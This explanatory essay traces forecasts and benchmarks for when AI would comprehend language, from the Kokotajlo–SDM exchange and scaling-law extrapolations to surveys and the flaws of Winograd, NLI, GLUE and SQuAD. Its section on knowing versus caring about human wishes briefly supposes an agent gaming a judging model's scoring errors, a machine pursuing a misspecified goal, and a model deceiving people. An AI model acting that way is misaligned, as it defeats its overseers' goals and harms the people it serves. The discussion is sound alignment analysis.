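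Both thought comprehension could come first, but they disagreed about how far ahead of other abilities it would arrive. On Kokotajlo's view, planning and independent action might need only some engineering once comprehension was there, while SDM thought they needed separate discoveries. Neither was certain. SDM allowed that a text predictor might surprise everyone with humanlike planning, since nobody knew how separable these abilities were. Kokotajlo had mentioned in the exchange that he meant to write about AI and persuasion, and by November Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, was considering how systems that were not agents might affect public debate.

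### How predictors became agents

Developers mostly took Kokotajlo's first route, retraining, and combined it with tool use, in which an ordinary program monitors the model's output. If the model writes a command to search the web or run code, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This is close to the village library procedure. The model still only produces tokens, but some of them now have effects outside the text.

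Only tool use gave SDM's prediction a fair test. In the spring of 2023, programmers working on projects such as AutoGPT connected GPT-4 to tools, ran it in a loop and asked it to pursue goals by itself. It could explain each step well, but it often repeated itself or drifted from its goal. "Incredibly dumb" is too harsh a description, but SDM's prediction was broadly right.

Reinforcement learning made a larger difference. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In a simple version, the adjustable values change in proportion to

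(R − R̄) Σ ∇ log p(token | preceding text)

where R is the score of an attempt, R̄ is the average score, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that makes a token more likely. The log p is the same quantity that appears in the loss. Prediction training raises the probability of what people wrote, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of what the model itself wrote, if it worked.

Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a faulty program, and two of the attempts pass the program's tests. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in the two successful attempts gets a weight of +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If the model reran the tests after each change in both successful attempts but seldom in the others, it will do so more often in the future. The model is now learning how to reach an outcome from the results of its own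 actions, so it does not need a person or a book to supply that rule.

The method's weakness is that the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average and every weight is zero. A network that started from random values would output gibberish and almost never repair a program, but one that has been trained on millions of programs and understands the request will sometimes succeed. With this method, then, some comprehension has to come first, because it produces the successes that reinforcement learning makes more frequent. The 2020 exchange only touched on this reason for the ordering claim. The comprehension need not be human-level, though, so the argument does not establish the full claim.

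Researchers had published the basic formula for the retraining by the early 1990s, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024, more than four years after GPT-3, and the computing was expensive. OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 show scores on a mathematics competition for high school students rising from about 26 to 88 percent as the computing power used for reinforcement learning grew about ten-thousandfold. Those problems have short answers that a program can check. By contrast, a project that lasts months gives only one score, at the end, and people may not agree on what it should be. Eight attempts at such a project take eight times as long or need eight copies of the situation.

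In a 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether people would soon be discussing a far larger model, used as the core of a planning agent trained on thousands of tasks at once, as if it were nothing special. He answered "Roughly, yes" in a note he added to the essay in October 2025.

Kokotajlo seems to have been closer to right than SDM about method. Developers turned text predictors into agents by retraining them, without first needing separate breakthroughs for discovering actions and for managing mental activity. SDM was right that prediction alone would leave a gap, and that a simple wrapper would not close it. Whether developers closed it "easily" is harder to judge, because the method was simple but expensive to carry out, and how far it extends to long projects is partly a question about planning itself.

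### Knowing a wish and caring about it

If machines understand people before they can act on their own, that may matter for safety. People concerned about powerful AI have long worried about how to specify its goals. A capable machine told to keep the kitchen clean might lock the family out, because the instruction leaves out almost everything the family cares about. Nobody knows how to write all of that into a program.

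In 2023 Barnett argued that language models had made this problem easier. GPT-4 could already identify locking the family out as a bad way to keep a kitchen clean, and it could judge many everyday situations about as sensibly as a typical person. Developers could therefore use a model's judgment instead of the explicit definition of human values they had once expected to need. In the formula above, the model would supply R by reading an account of what an agent did and scoring how well those actions served the family.

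The usual reply is that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. Rob Bensinger made this argument in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed with his opponents that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant, but argued that if they had already given it a different goal, this knowledge would give it no reason to change. He also thought that a machine could become very good at programming, and start improving itself, well before it was any good at understanding human values. By the time it understood them, it would be too late to use that understanding to set its goals.

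The second point depends on the order in which the abilities arrive, and language models have made it look much weaker. They could discuss human values in some detail while they were still poor agents, so developers could draw on that understanding when deciding what to train the next agent to do. The first point does not depend on order. When Barnett's essay appeared, Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another longtime writer on AI risk, replied that their concern had always been how to get human values into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. Barnett already agreed that getting a machine to adopt a goal was a further problem. He thought that specifying the goal had become easier.

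This is still a real gain, though it may be smaller than it looks. Training rewards an agent for whatever the judging model scores highly, including results it scores highly by mistake, and a capable agent that makes millions of attempts will probably find some of these errors. A judging model that is reliable about ordinary kitchens may be unreliable about the strange ones such an agent would produce.

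The way models learn from text also gives some support to Bensinger's distinction. To reach a low loss, a model must predict both a nurse's advice to a frightened patient and a swindler's letter to a lonely widower. To write either convincingly, it has to understand what the reader wants. Training rewards accurate prediction of both equally, so whether an agent uses that understanding to help people or to cheat them depends on what developers do afterwards.

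## Forecasts of when machines would understand language

SDM's date for language comprehension, perhaps 2025, was one person's judgment. In the same year, Gwern tried to calculate one.

### From loss to a date

Gwern started from the finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, or arithmetic operations, on training it. The curve through GPT-3 and its smaller relatives is

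loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of surprise that natural logarithms produce, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

Gwern guessed that a person's loss would be about half of GPT-3's, or 0.86. He then asked how many times GPT-3's compute, x, a model would need to match it:

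2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

Dividing 2.57 by 0.86 gives 2.99. Raising that to the power of 1/0.048, or about 20.8, gives 8 billion petaflop/s-days, and dividing by 3,640 gives x ≈ 2.2 million. x is this large because the exponent is small. On this curve, a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by less than a third.

To turn this into a date, Gwern assumed that the compute behind the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. He counted 22 doublings, or a little over six years, which gave 2027. (A 2.2-million-fold increase takes only about 21 doublings, so the date should be some three months earlier.) He thought this "a little unlikely" and also estimated a date from prices. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, a human-level model would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If better hardware and algorithms halved the price every 16 months, it would cost about $1 billion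 in 2038.

Compute then grew more slowly than that. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and at the earlier rate compute would have doubled ten times, to about a thousand times as much. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 64 times as much as for GPT-3. That is a doubling every 5.7 months, and at that rate Gwern's target would be reached in 2030.

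The forecast date depends even more on the guess at human loss than on the growth rate. If human loss were 1.2, a model would need about 2,100 times GPT-3's compute, and if it were 0.7, about 160 million times. At Gwern's growth rate, those amounts would be reached in 2023 and 2028.

Gwern's factor of two came mainly from LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage of fiction. Results were reported as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely words. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with a few. OpenAI had put human perplexity at 1 to 2 without giving a source, and Gwern thought it was closer to 1. But LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word two people had guessed correctly, so people will do better on it than on ordinary text.

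His other estimate of human performance is 0.7 bits per character. A token averages about four characters, so this is 2.8 bits, or 1.9 nats, per token. GPT-3's loss was already lower than that, so by this estimate it already predicted text better than people do, whereas by the first estimate it needed 2 million times more compute to match them.

If the second estimate is right, human-level loss doesn't imply human-level comprehension, because GPT-3 clearly didn't understand text as well as people do. One commenter argued that this is to be expected, because a model can beat people at guessing words through superhuman memory and analysis of the author's vocabulary, neither of which requires following the story.

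Gwern's formula also lets the loss fall to zero, although nobody could predict every word of a text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. They estimated E at 1.69. We can't compare this directly with 0.86 because they used different text and tokens, but Gwern's target may be lower than any model could reach. The same work showed that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. One reader compared the old and new curves by eye and thought that 10²⁵ operations could now achieve what had seemed to need 10²⁷.

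Matthew Barnett, who made the 2019 forecast about natural language processing, later looked for a better way to define the human level. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the model's loss is d above the lowest possible loss, an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities gains about d nats of evidence per token and needs roughly 1.76/d tokens to be 90 percent sure. If d is 0.02, that is 88 tokens. A human judge who picks up evidence ten times more slowly would need 880 tokens, or a page or two. Halving d doubles the amount of text needed, so with more training the model can pass for a person over gradually longer texts.

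They treated the result as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level ability, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Their guesses for how many times slower human judges are ranged from about 10 to about 290, and they proposed experiments to narrow this range. Probably no single number would work, because readers may never notice that a novel has slightly too many commas but will notice at once if a dead character reappears alive.

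### Extrapolating test scores

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden made a forecast more directly in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, by extrapolating scores on the tests that OpenAI had given to GPT-3 and seven smaller models. The tests fell into eleven categories, most of them about language. The models had to translate sentences, answer questions about a paragraph, pick the right ending for a story, and work out whom a pronoun referred to. They also had to do arithmetic and unscramble words.

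Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale:

normalized score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about 5 points above it. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25 percent. If people get 90 percent, the maximum is 95, and a model that gets 60 percent has a normalized score of (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5.

He plotted these scores against each model's loss and fitted both straight lines and S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. He then used the scaling formulas of the time to calculate how much compute each loss would take. Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose sharply. He thought this was because they were narrow tasks with a trick to them. On one test of logical consistency, whose questions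 were written by people paid to fool earlier models, scores had barely begun to improve even with GPT-3.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought that enlarging the models alone would more likely than not be enough with 100,000 to a million times more compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Allowing for better software and five to ten years of cheaper hardware, he lowered the estimate to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion.

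Finnveden expected a model with such scores to be good enough for customer service, routine correspondence and finding citations. But he didn't think the scores would be much direct evidence that it could make longer-term plans, deeply understand particular people or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. His view is close to the claim that AI masters language comprehension before other general abilities, though the tests he used covered much less than broad comprehension.

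Finnveden also discussed Ajeya Cotra's model of AI progress, which implies a delay between human-level language prediction and human-level performance on longer tasks. In Cotra's model, a network needs about the same number of adjustable values for short tasks as for long ones, but each training example for a long task takes more compute because it takes longer to find out whether a change helped. A language model gets feedback on every token, while some tasks might need 100,000 times as much data before the result is clear. If training compute rises in proportion, human-level performance on those tasks would require about 17 more doublings of compute than human-level prediction, or about eight years at the rate compute grew between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Cotra called the amount of data needed to see whether a change helped the "horizon length", and Finnveden was unsure that this was a coherent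 quantity. The estimate also assumes that a network learns the long task from scratch, whereas developers later started from models that could already read.

Finnveden's curves predicted the average scores of later models well. In April 2022 he added Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion adjustable values, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. Its average score matched the trend. Its scores for reading comprehension and common sense also matched their own trends, but its scores for story completion, pronoun puzzles and factual questions fell below the trends for those tasks. A year later, PaLM 2 was also close to the trend for average scores, although Finnveden had to rely on a leak for the model's size.

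GPT-4 was a weaker test because OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on pronoun puzzles and on reading passages that required arithmetic, and about as expected on everyday events. Its average was again on trend. Finnveden had thought that better algorithms would put GPT-4 above the trend, so he found this slightly disappointing.

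By then Finnveden estimated that a normalized score of 90 percent would take about ten times more compute, and 95 percent about a thousand times more. The last few points are hard to forecast, partly because errors in the answer key can make them unattainable. One critic argued that S-curves extrapolate badly and that it would be better to fit a curve whose slope can change along the way. If so, the speed at which models rise above guessing may be a poor guide to how fast they approach the top. Finnveden found this plausible but worried that his data were too noisy to fit such a curve.

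Epoch AI tested the general method in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using 36 models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. It hid the results of the larger models, fitted S-curves to the rest, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The average error on overall scores was 6 percentage points for models with ten times more compute than those used in the fit. Individual tasks were harder to predict, with errors under 10 percent for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

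An error of 6 points can still shift a forecast date considerably. Suppose an S-curve predicts a rise from 50 to 80 percent with ten times more compute. On that curve, going from 74 to 86 percent (6 points either side of 80) takes about 3.6 times more compute, or ten months at the rate compute grew between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Epoch estimated from its curves that a model would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, only three times its estimate for GPT-4. It put the chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 90 percent. The researchers counted a score of 80 percent as human level, and many of the tasks have little to do with reading.

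Forecasters cannot use any of these curves to predict a change in how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

### The order that researchers expected

Surveys can cover abilities that cannot be forecast by fitting a curve to reading scores. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various things. For each ability, some researchers give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines will have it, and others give the chance that machines will have it by fixed years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers before combining them (*2023 Expert Survey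 on Progress in AI*, 2023).

The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), collected 352 responses in 2016. These are some of the median dates, with the language tasks marked:

| Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 2022 |
| Translating (language) | 2024 |
| Writing a high school essay (language) | 2026 |
| Explaining its own moves in a game (language) | 2026 |
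| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working as a retail salesperson | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book (language) | 2049 |
| Winning the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

Researchers expected AI to manage everyday language tasks long before surgery or serious mathematics, which fits the claim that AI will master language comprehension before other general abilities. But they expected it to write a bestselling book a quarter of a century later than a school essay, perhaps because a book takes planning as well as language. The one-year gap between writing essays and driving trucks means little, because each respondent answered only a random subset of the questions.

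None of these tasks tests comprehension alone. A translator has to understand the text and also write well in another language, and a program can explain its chess move plausibly even if the explanation has nothing to do with why it chose the move.

By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could write a passable school essay, several years before the survey's median date for that task, while no robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. The researchers seem to have been further off about mathematics. The survey implied a gap of 24 years between school essays and difficult mathematics competitions, but reasoning models were doing very well in such competitions by 2025, only a few years after ChatGPT could write the essays.

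*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who expected AI to reach most of the 39 milestones within ten years, including the ordinary language tasks. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch, or download a language model and train it further, without help. Both tasks require independent action, so by then researchers expected language to come only shortly before independent action, at least in software.

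In 2023, researchers expected only six milestones to be more than ten years away, all in research or skilled manual work. They expected machines to be able to replicate a good machine learning paper and work out the equations that govern a virtual world in 12 years, wire a new house in 17, and write a good machine learning paper in 19. They expected proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal to take 22 years and solving a famous open problem to take 27.

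AI Impacts also asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 respondents gave this an even chance by 2061. The date was still about 2060 in the 2022 survey but moved to 2047 a year later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that it moved to 2042 in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 2016 respondents expected a 37-year gap between translation and high-level machine intelligence, while those in the latest survey expected high-level machine intelligence within 18 years of being asked.

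These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The forecast was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the latest one, which is 56 years later than the latest forecast for every task. That makes little sense, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites such differences as a general weakness of expert surveys. The order of the individual tasks may be more reliable than the dates, because the questions about them have a similar form.

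The shift to earlier dates may also partly reflect a change in respondents, because AI Impacts invited authors from two venues until 2022 and from six since 2023, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In the latest survey, about 10 percent of those invited replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less than before. The respondents also answered only three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

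### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, which they can revise as events unfold. Its question *When will a language model be developed* (2021), from September 2021, was about language alone. It asked when a model's output would test at roughly the level of a person's. The median forecast was June 5, 2024, and the middle half of the distribution ran from May 2023 to February 2027. This is much earlier than most forecasts of general AI, but only 36 people contributed.

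A much more popular question asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
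4. It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game, so a combination of four specialized programs would not qualify.

The first two conditions are language tests. The pronoun puzzle condition seems to be met, or very nearly met. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on the usual version in 2023, and models have improved considerably since. It is less clear whether the Turing test condition is met. Some models have fooled judges in short conversations, but the Loebner contest no longer takes place, so somebody would have to decide what counts as an equivalent.

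GPT-4 also scored well above the required level in SAT mathematics. But it was trained on much of the internet, so its training data almost certainly included more than ten of these exams, which would exceed the limit.

The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game that researchers chose because it gives so little feedback. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before the first door will open, and random button-pressing almost never gets that far. Success within 100 hours takes exploration and some planning. Someone also has to run the attempt with the same system that passed the other tests, and AI companies have little reason to do that for such an old game.

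The composite question resolves only when all four conditions are met, so its date can be much later than the date for comprehension. For example, if each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met by some year, the chance of all four being met by then would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

Metaculus also has a stricter question about when the first "general" AI will arrive. This question adds a two-hour adversarial Turing test, harder exams and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions. Forecasters have given "general" AI a later date than "weakly general" AI.

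## Tests on sentences and short passages

The Winograd schemas in Metaculus's question, like most of the tests in Finnveden's forecasts, use only a sentence, a pair of sentences or a paragraph at a time. AI systems reached the published human scores on several such tests between 2018 and 2021, so these results are some of the earliest evidence on when machines came to comprehend language. But all of these tests have faults, some of which affect how to interpret the dates.

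### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed using them to test machines. He named them after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in his thesis. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

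In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. A smaller trophy or a larger suitcase would solve the problem, so only the trophy can be too large and only the suitcase can be too small. Because the grammar is identical in both versions, a reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" refers to.

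The system receives one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and picks which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will choose the suitcase whichever sentence it receives, and be right half the time, no better than guessing. People get about 95 percent right. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations would settle, such as one where a race car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

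*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly systems improved. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems tried a first round of 60 pronoun puzzles from books and other published texts. In one, from *Little Women*, they had to work out who "she" was when Mrs. March gave a mother some gruel while "she" dressed the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The best system got 58 percent, and none qualified for the second round, which would have used Winograd schemas. In May 2019 a language model got 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and in November another got 90.1 percent. Developers had trained both models further on similar puzzles, but GPT-3 got 88.3 percent the next year without such training.

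Some of the 273 sentences were easier than Levesque intended. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" refers to. Other researchers found 37 sentences like this. These sentences can't explain the later scores, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57 percent.

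In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to make a larger and harder version. They paid online workers to write roughly 77,000 sentences and kept the 53,000 that other workers judged clear and correctly labeled. They then trained simple classifiers on a neural network's numerical summaries of the sentences and discarded items that the classifiers usually got right. This left about 12,300 items, though the full release has 44,000. People scored 94 percent, while the best model of 2019 scored 79.1 percent after training on about 41,000 examples and 59.4 percent after training on 800.

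Later models did better but still scored below humans. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 83.7 percent for Google's Gemma 2. The questions may account for part of the gap. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of them flawed, and discarding the items a classifier gets right tends to keep the mislabeled ones.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom organized the original challenge, conclude that it was easy for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had expected a system that could solve it to also do things only people had been able to do. They now think it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve the puzzles the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would come up with clever tricks for the challenge's one narrow type of sentence.

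Their evidence is strongest for systems trained specifically on these puzzles. One group of researchers found that these systems did much worse under stricter training and scoring, but Kocijan and colleagues note that this work did not cover models trained only to predict text. GPT-3's score is harder to dismiss as a trick. It suggests that by 2020 machines could usually work out what a pronoun refers to in a short, carefully written sentence. This is one of the lower levels of comprehension, and following a novel requires far more.

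### Inference between two sentences

A test of natural language inference gives the system two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them is a contradiction.

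The two largest tests of this kind at the time were SNLI, which takes its premises from photo captions, and MultiNLI, which takes them from more varied texts. To make them, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to label each pair from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI pairs and about 53 percent of MultiNLI pairs. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

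This was possible because the workers had fallen into habits. They often added "not" or "nobody" to write a contradiction quickly. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some", and for a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or a purpose. Length was also a clue, because about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors".

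Gururangan and colleagues next divided the test items by whether the classifier had answered them correctly from the hypothesis alone. One of the best systems of the time scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, but 93.4 percent on the items the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest. Because 72.7 percent is still about twice what guessing would achieve, the system must have been using the premises too. But its overall score overstated how well it understood the sentences.

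Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also identify the labels of model-written hypotheses without the premises. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on people's, which suggests that the models' writing has patterns in common. Researchers also still use SNLI, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody" and "never" as signs of a contradiction.

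### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, averages a system's scores on nine tests. Four are inference tests, including a version of the Winograd schemas. In the other five, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favorable, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent, and how similar two sentences are.

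The human score comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Nangia and Bowman gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. These answers scored 87.1 on average. The best system scored 83.9 on May 24, 2019. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that a system had reached 88.4 by early July.

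People did worst relative to machines when the meaning of the labels was unclear. On the Quora questions, the workers agreed with the official answer 80.4 percent of the time, and BigBird agreed 89.6 percent of the time. Nangia and Bowman could not find a short rule that matched the official labels, whereas BigBird had learned from 364,000 labeled examples. On items where all five workers agreed, the average human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. So about half of the points people lost may have come from questions with no clear answer.

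Wang and colleagues designed SuperGLUE as a harder replacement. They invited task proposals, received about 30, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. The table shows the eight tasks they kept, with the human scores and the best scores among the five leading systems. The scores come from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023).

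| Task | What the system decides | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are true | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a sentence about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 |
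| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Some items require the system to infer something the passage doesn't state. In one MultiRC story, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party, and one is too sick to come. On the day, all five turn up. The system has to conclude that the sick friend recovered.

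The average human score on SuperGLUE is 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa exceeded that score in January 2021 with 90.3, less than two years after the test appeared.

Tedeschi and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to people. For most of the tasks, the human score comes from only 100 items, while systems answer the whole test. On BoolQ, a human score of 89 from 100 items has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 could easily be due to chance. The workers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, which may have given them little reason to read carefully. Some official answers are also wrong. One BoolQ answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, although the accompanying passage describes the gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

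A more important limitation for dating broad comprehension is that the top systems had been trained on labeled examples of each task. In 2023, other researchers tested ChatGPT on the tasks without such training, and it scored 86.8 on BoolQ but only 64.6 on WiC, where guessing gets 50. This general-purpose model was thus still behind people on tasks where specialized models had matched or nearly matched them two years earlier.

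The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. In a chapter for the OECD, Yvette Graham, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, compared AI with different levels of human skill. She judged that in July 2022 the best systems were better at understanding language than people with weak reading and listening skills. But when these systems had to link all the mentions of the same person or thing in ordinary documents, they scored about 81 percent on a measure that counts both missed and false links. Graham thought the systems were unlikely to be better at this than an average reader, although Winograd schemas had seemed nearly solved since 2019.

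### SQuAD and the extra sentence

In SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers released in 2016, a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and marks the words that answer a question about it. The human score, 82.3 percent exact matches, comes from comparing one worker's answer with other workers' answers to the same question. This probably understates how well people read, because two workers can both understand the paragraph and mark slightly different words. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score in January 2018.

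Every question in the first version of SQuAD has an answer in the paragraph, so a system can do well by finding the phrase that looks most relevant. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. In their best-known example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph says it was John Elway. The added sentence says that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Although this is irrelevant to the question, a system that had answered correctly now chose Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 75 to 36 percent.

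A person who understands the paragraph can ignore the extra sentence, so the result is good evidence that these systems were mostly matching words, even though some would soon reach the human score. SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, addresses part of the problem by adding questions that the paragraph does not answer. The system has to identify these questions as unanswerable. Systems passed the human score on that version in 2019.

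### Other languages

All of these tests are in English, and some are hard to translate. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the pronoun's gender shows which one is meant. Kocijan and colleagues report that translators had to change some Winograd schemas in French and Portuguese to avoid such clues, and that the Portuguese translators dropped eight.

Belebele, which Meta released in 2023, uses the same short passages and multiple-choice questions in 122 languages and language varieties, so scores can be compared across them. GPT-3.5 answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly in English but only about half on average across all the languages, where guessing would get a quarter right. On XTREME, an older set of tests covering dozens of languages, people still outscored machines on every task in 2023, by 8 points overall, according to Tedeschi and colleagues.

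More recent models are better, but they have not improved equally in every language. For Global PIQA, from 2025, more than 300 researchers wrote questions by hand about everyday physical tasks in over 100 languages. It tests practical knowledge as well as reading, and guessing gets 50 percent. The best models do well on average, but their accuracy is up to 37 points lower in some languages with little text online. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) cites TurkBench, a Turkish benchmark on which the best of 27 openly available models averaged 78.6 across 21 kinds of task in 2026.

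We would expect uneven results like these from training on text, since there is much less text in Yoruba than in English. They also make it harder to say when AI reached broad comprehension, which includes comprehension across languages. No person reads a hundred languages, so it would be unreasonable to require that of a machine before calling it human-level. It is fairer to compare the machine with native readers of each language and accept that it will reach their level at different times in different languages.

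### When the answer key is arbitrary

An NLP researcher who replied to Finnveden's forecasts argued that matching the human score on an ambiguous test is much easier than reading as people do. This objection applies to most of these tests. Workers who label sentences have no context or practical purpose to guide them, so they interpret difficult items differently, and their disagreements lower the human score. A system can then match that score by giving any plausible answer to the difficult items, even if it lacks the understanding that leads a person to prefer one interpretation.

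Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the official answers to 100 of them are arbitrary, because careful readers would split evenly. A perfect reader gets the 900 clear questions right and, on average, 50 of the others, for a score of 95 percent. This is the test's noise ceiling, the score above which it can't tell better readers from worse ones. In general,

expected score = 0.9 × a + 0.05

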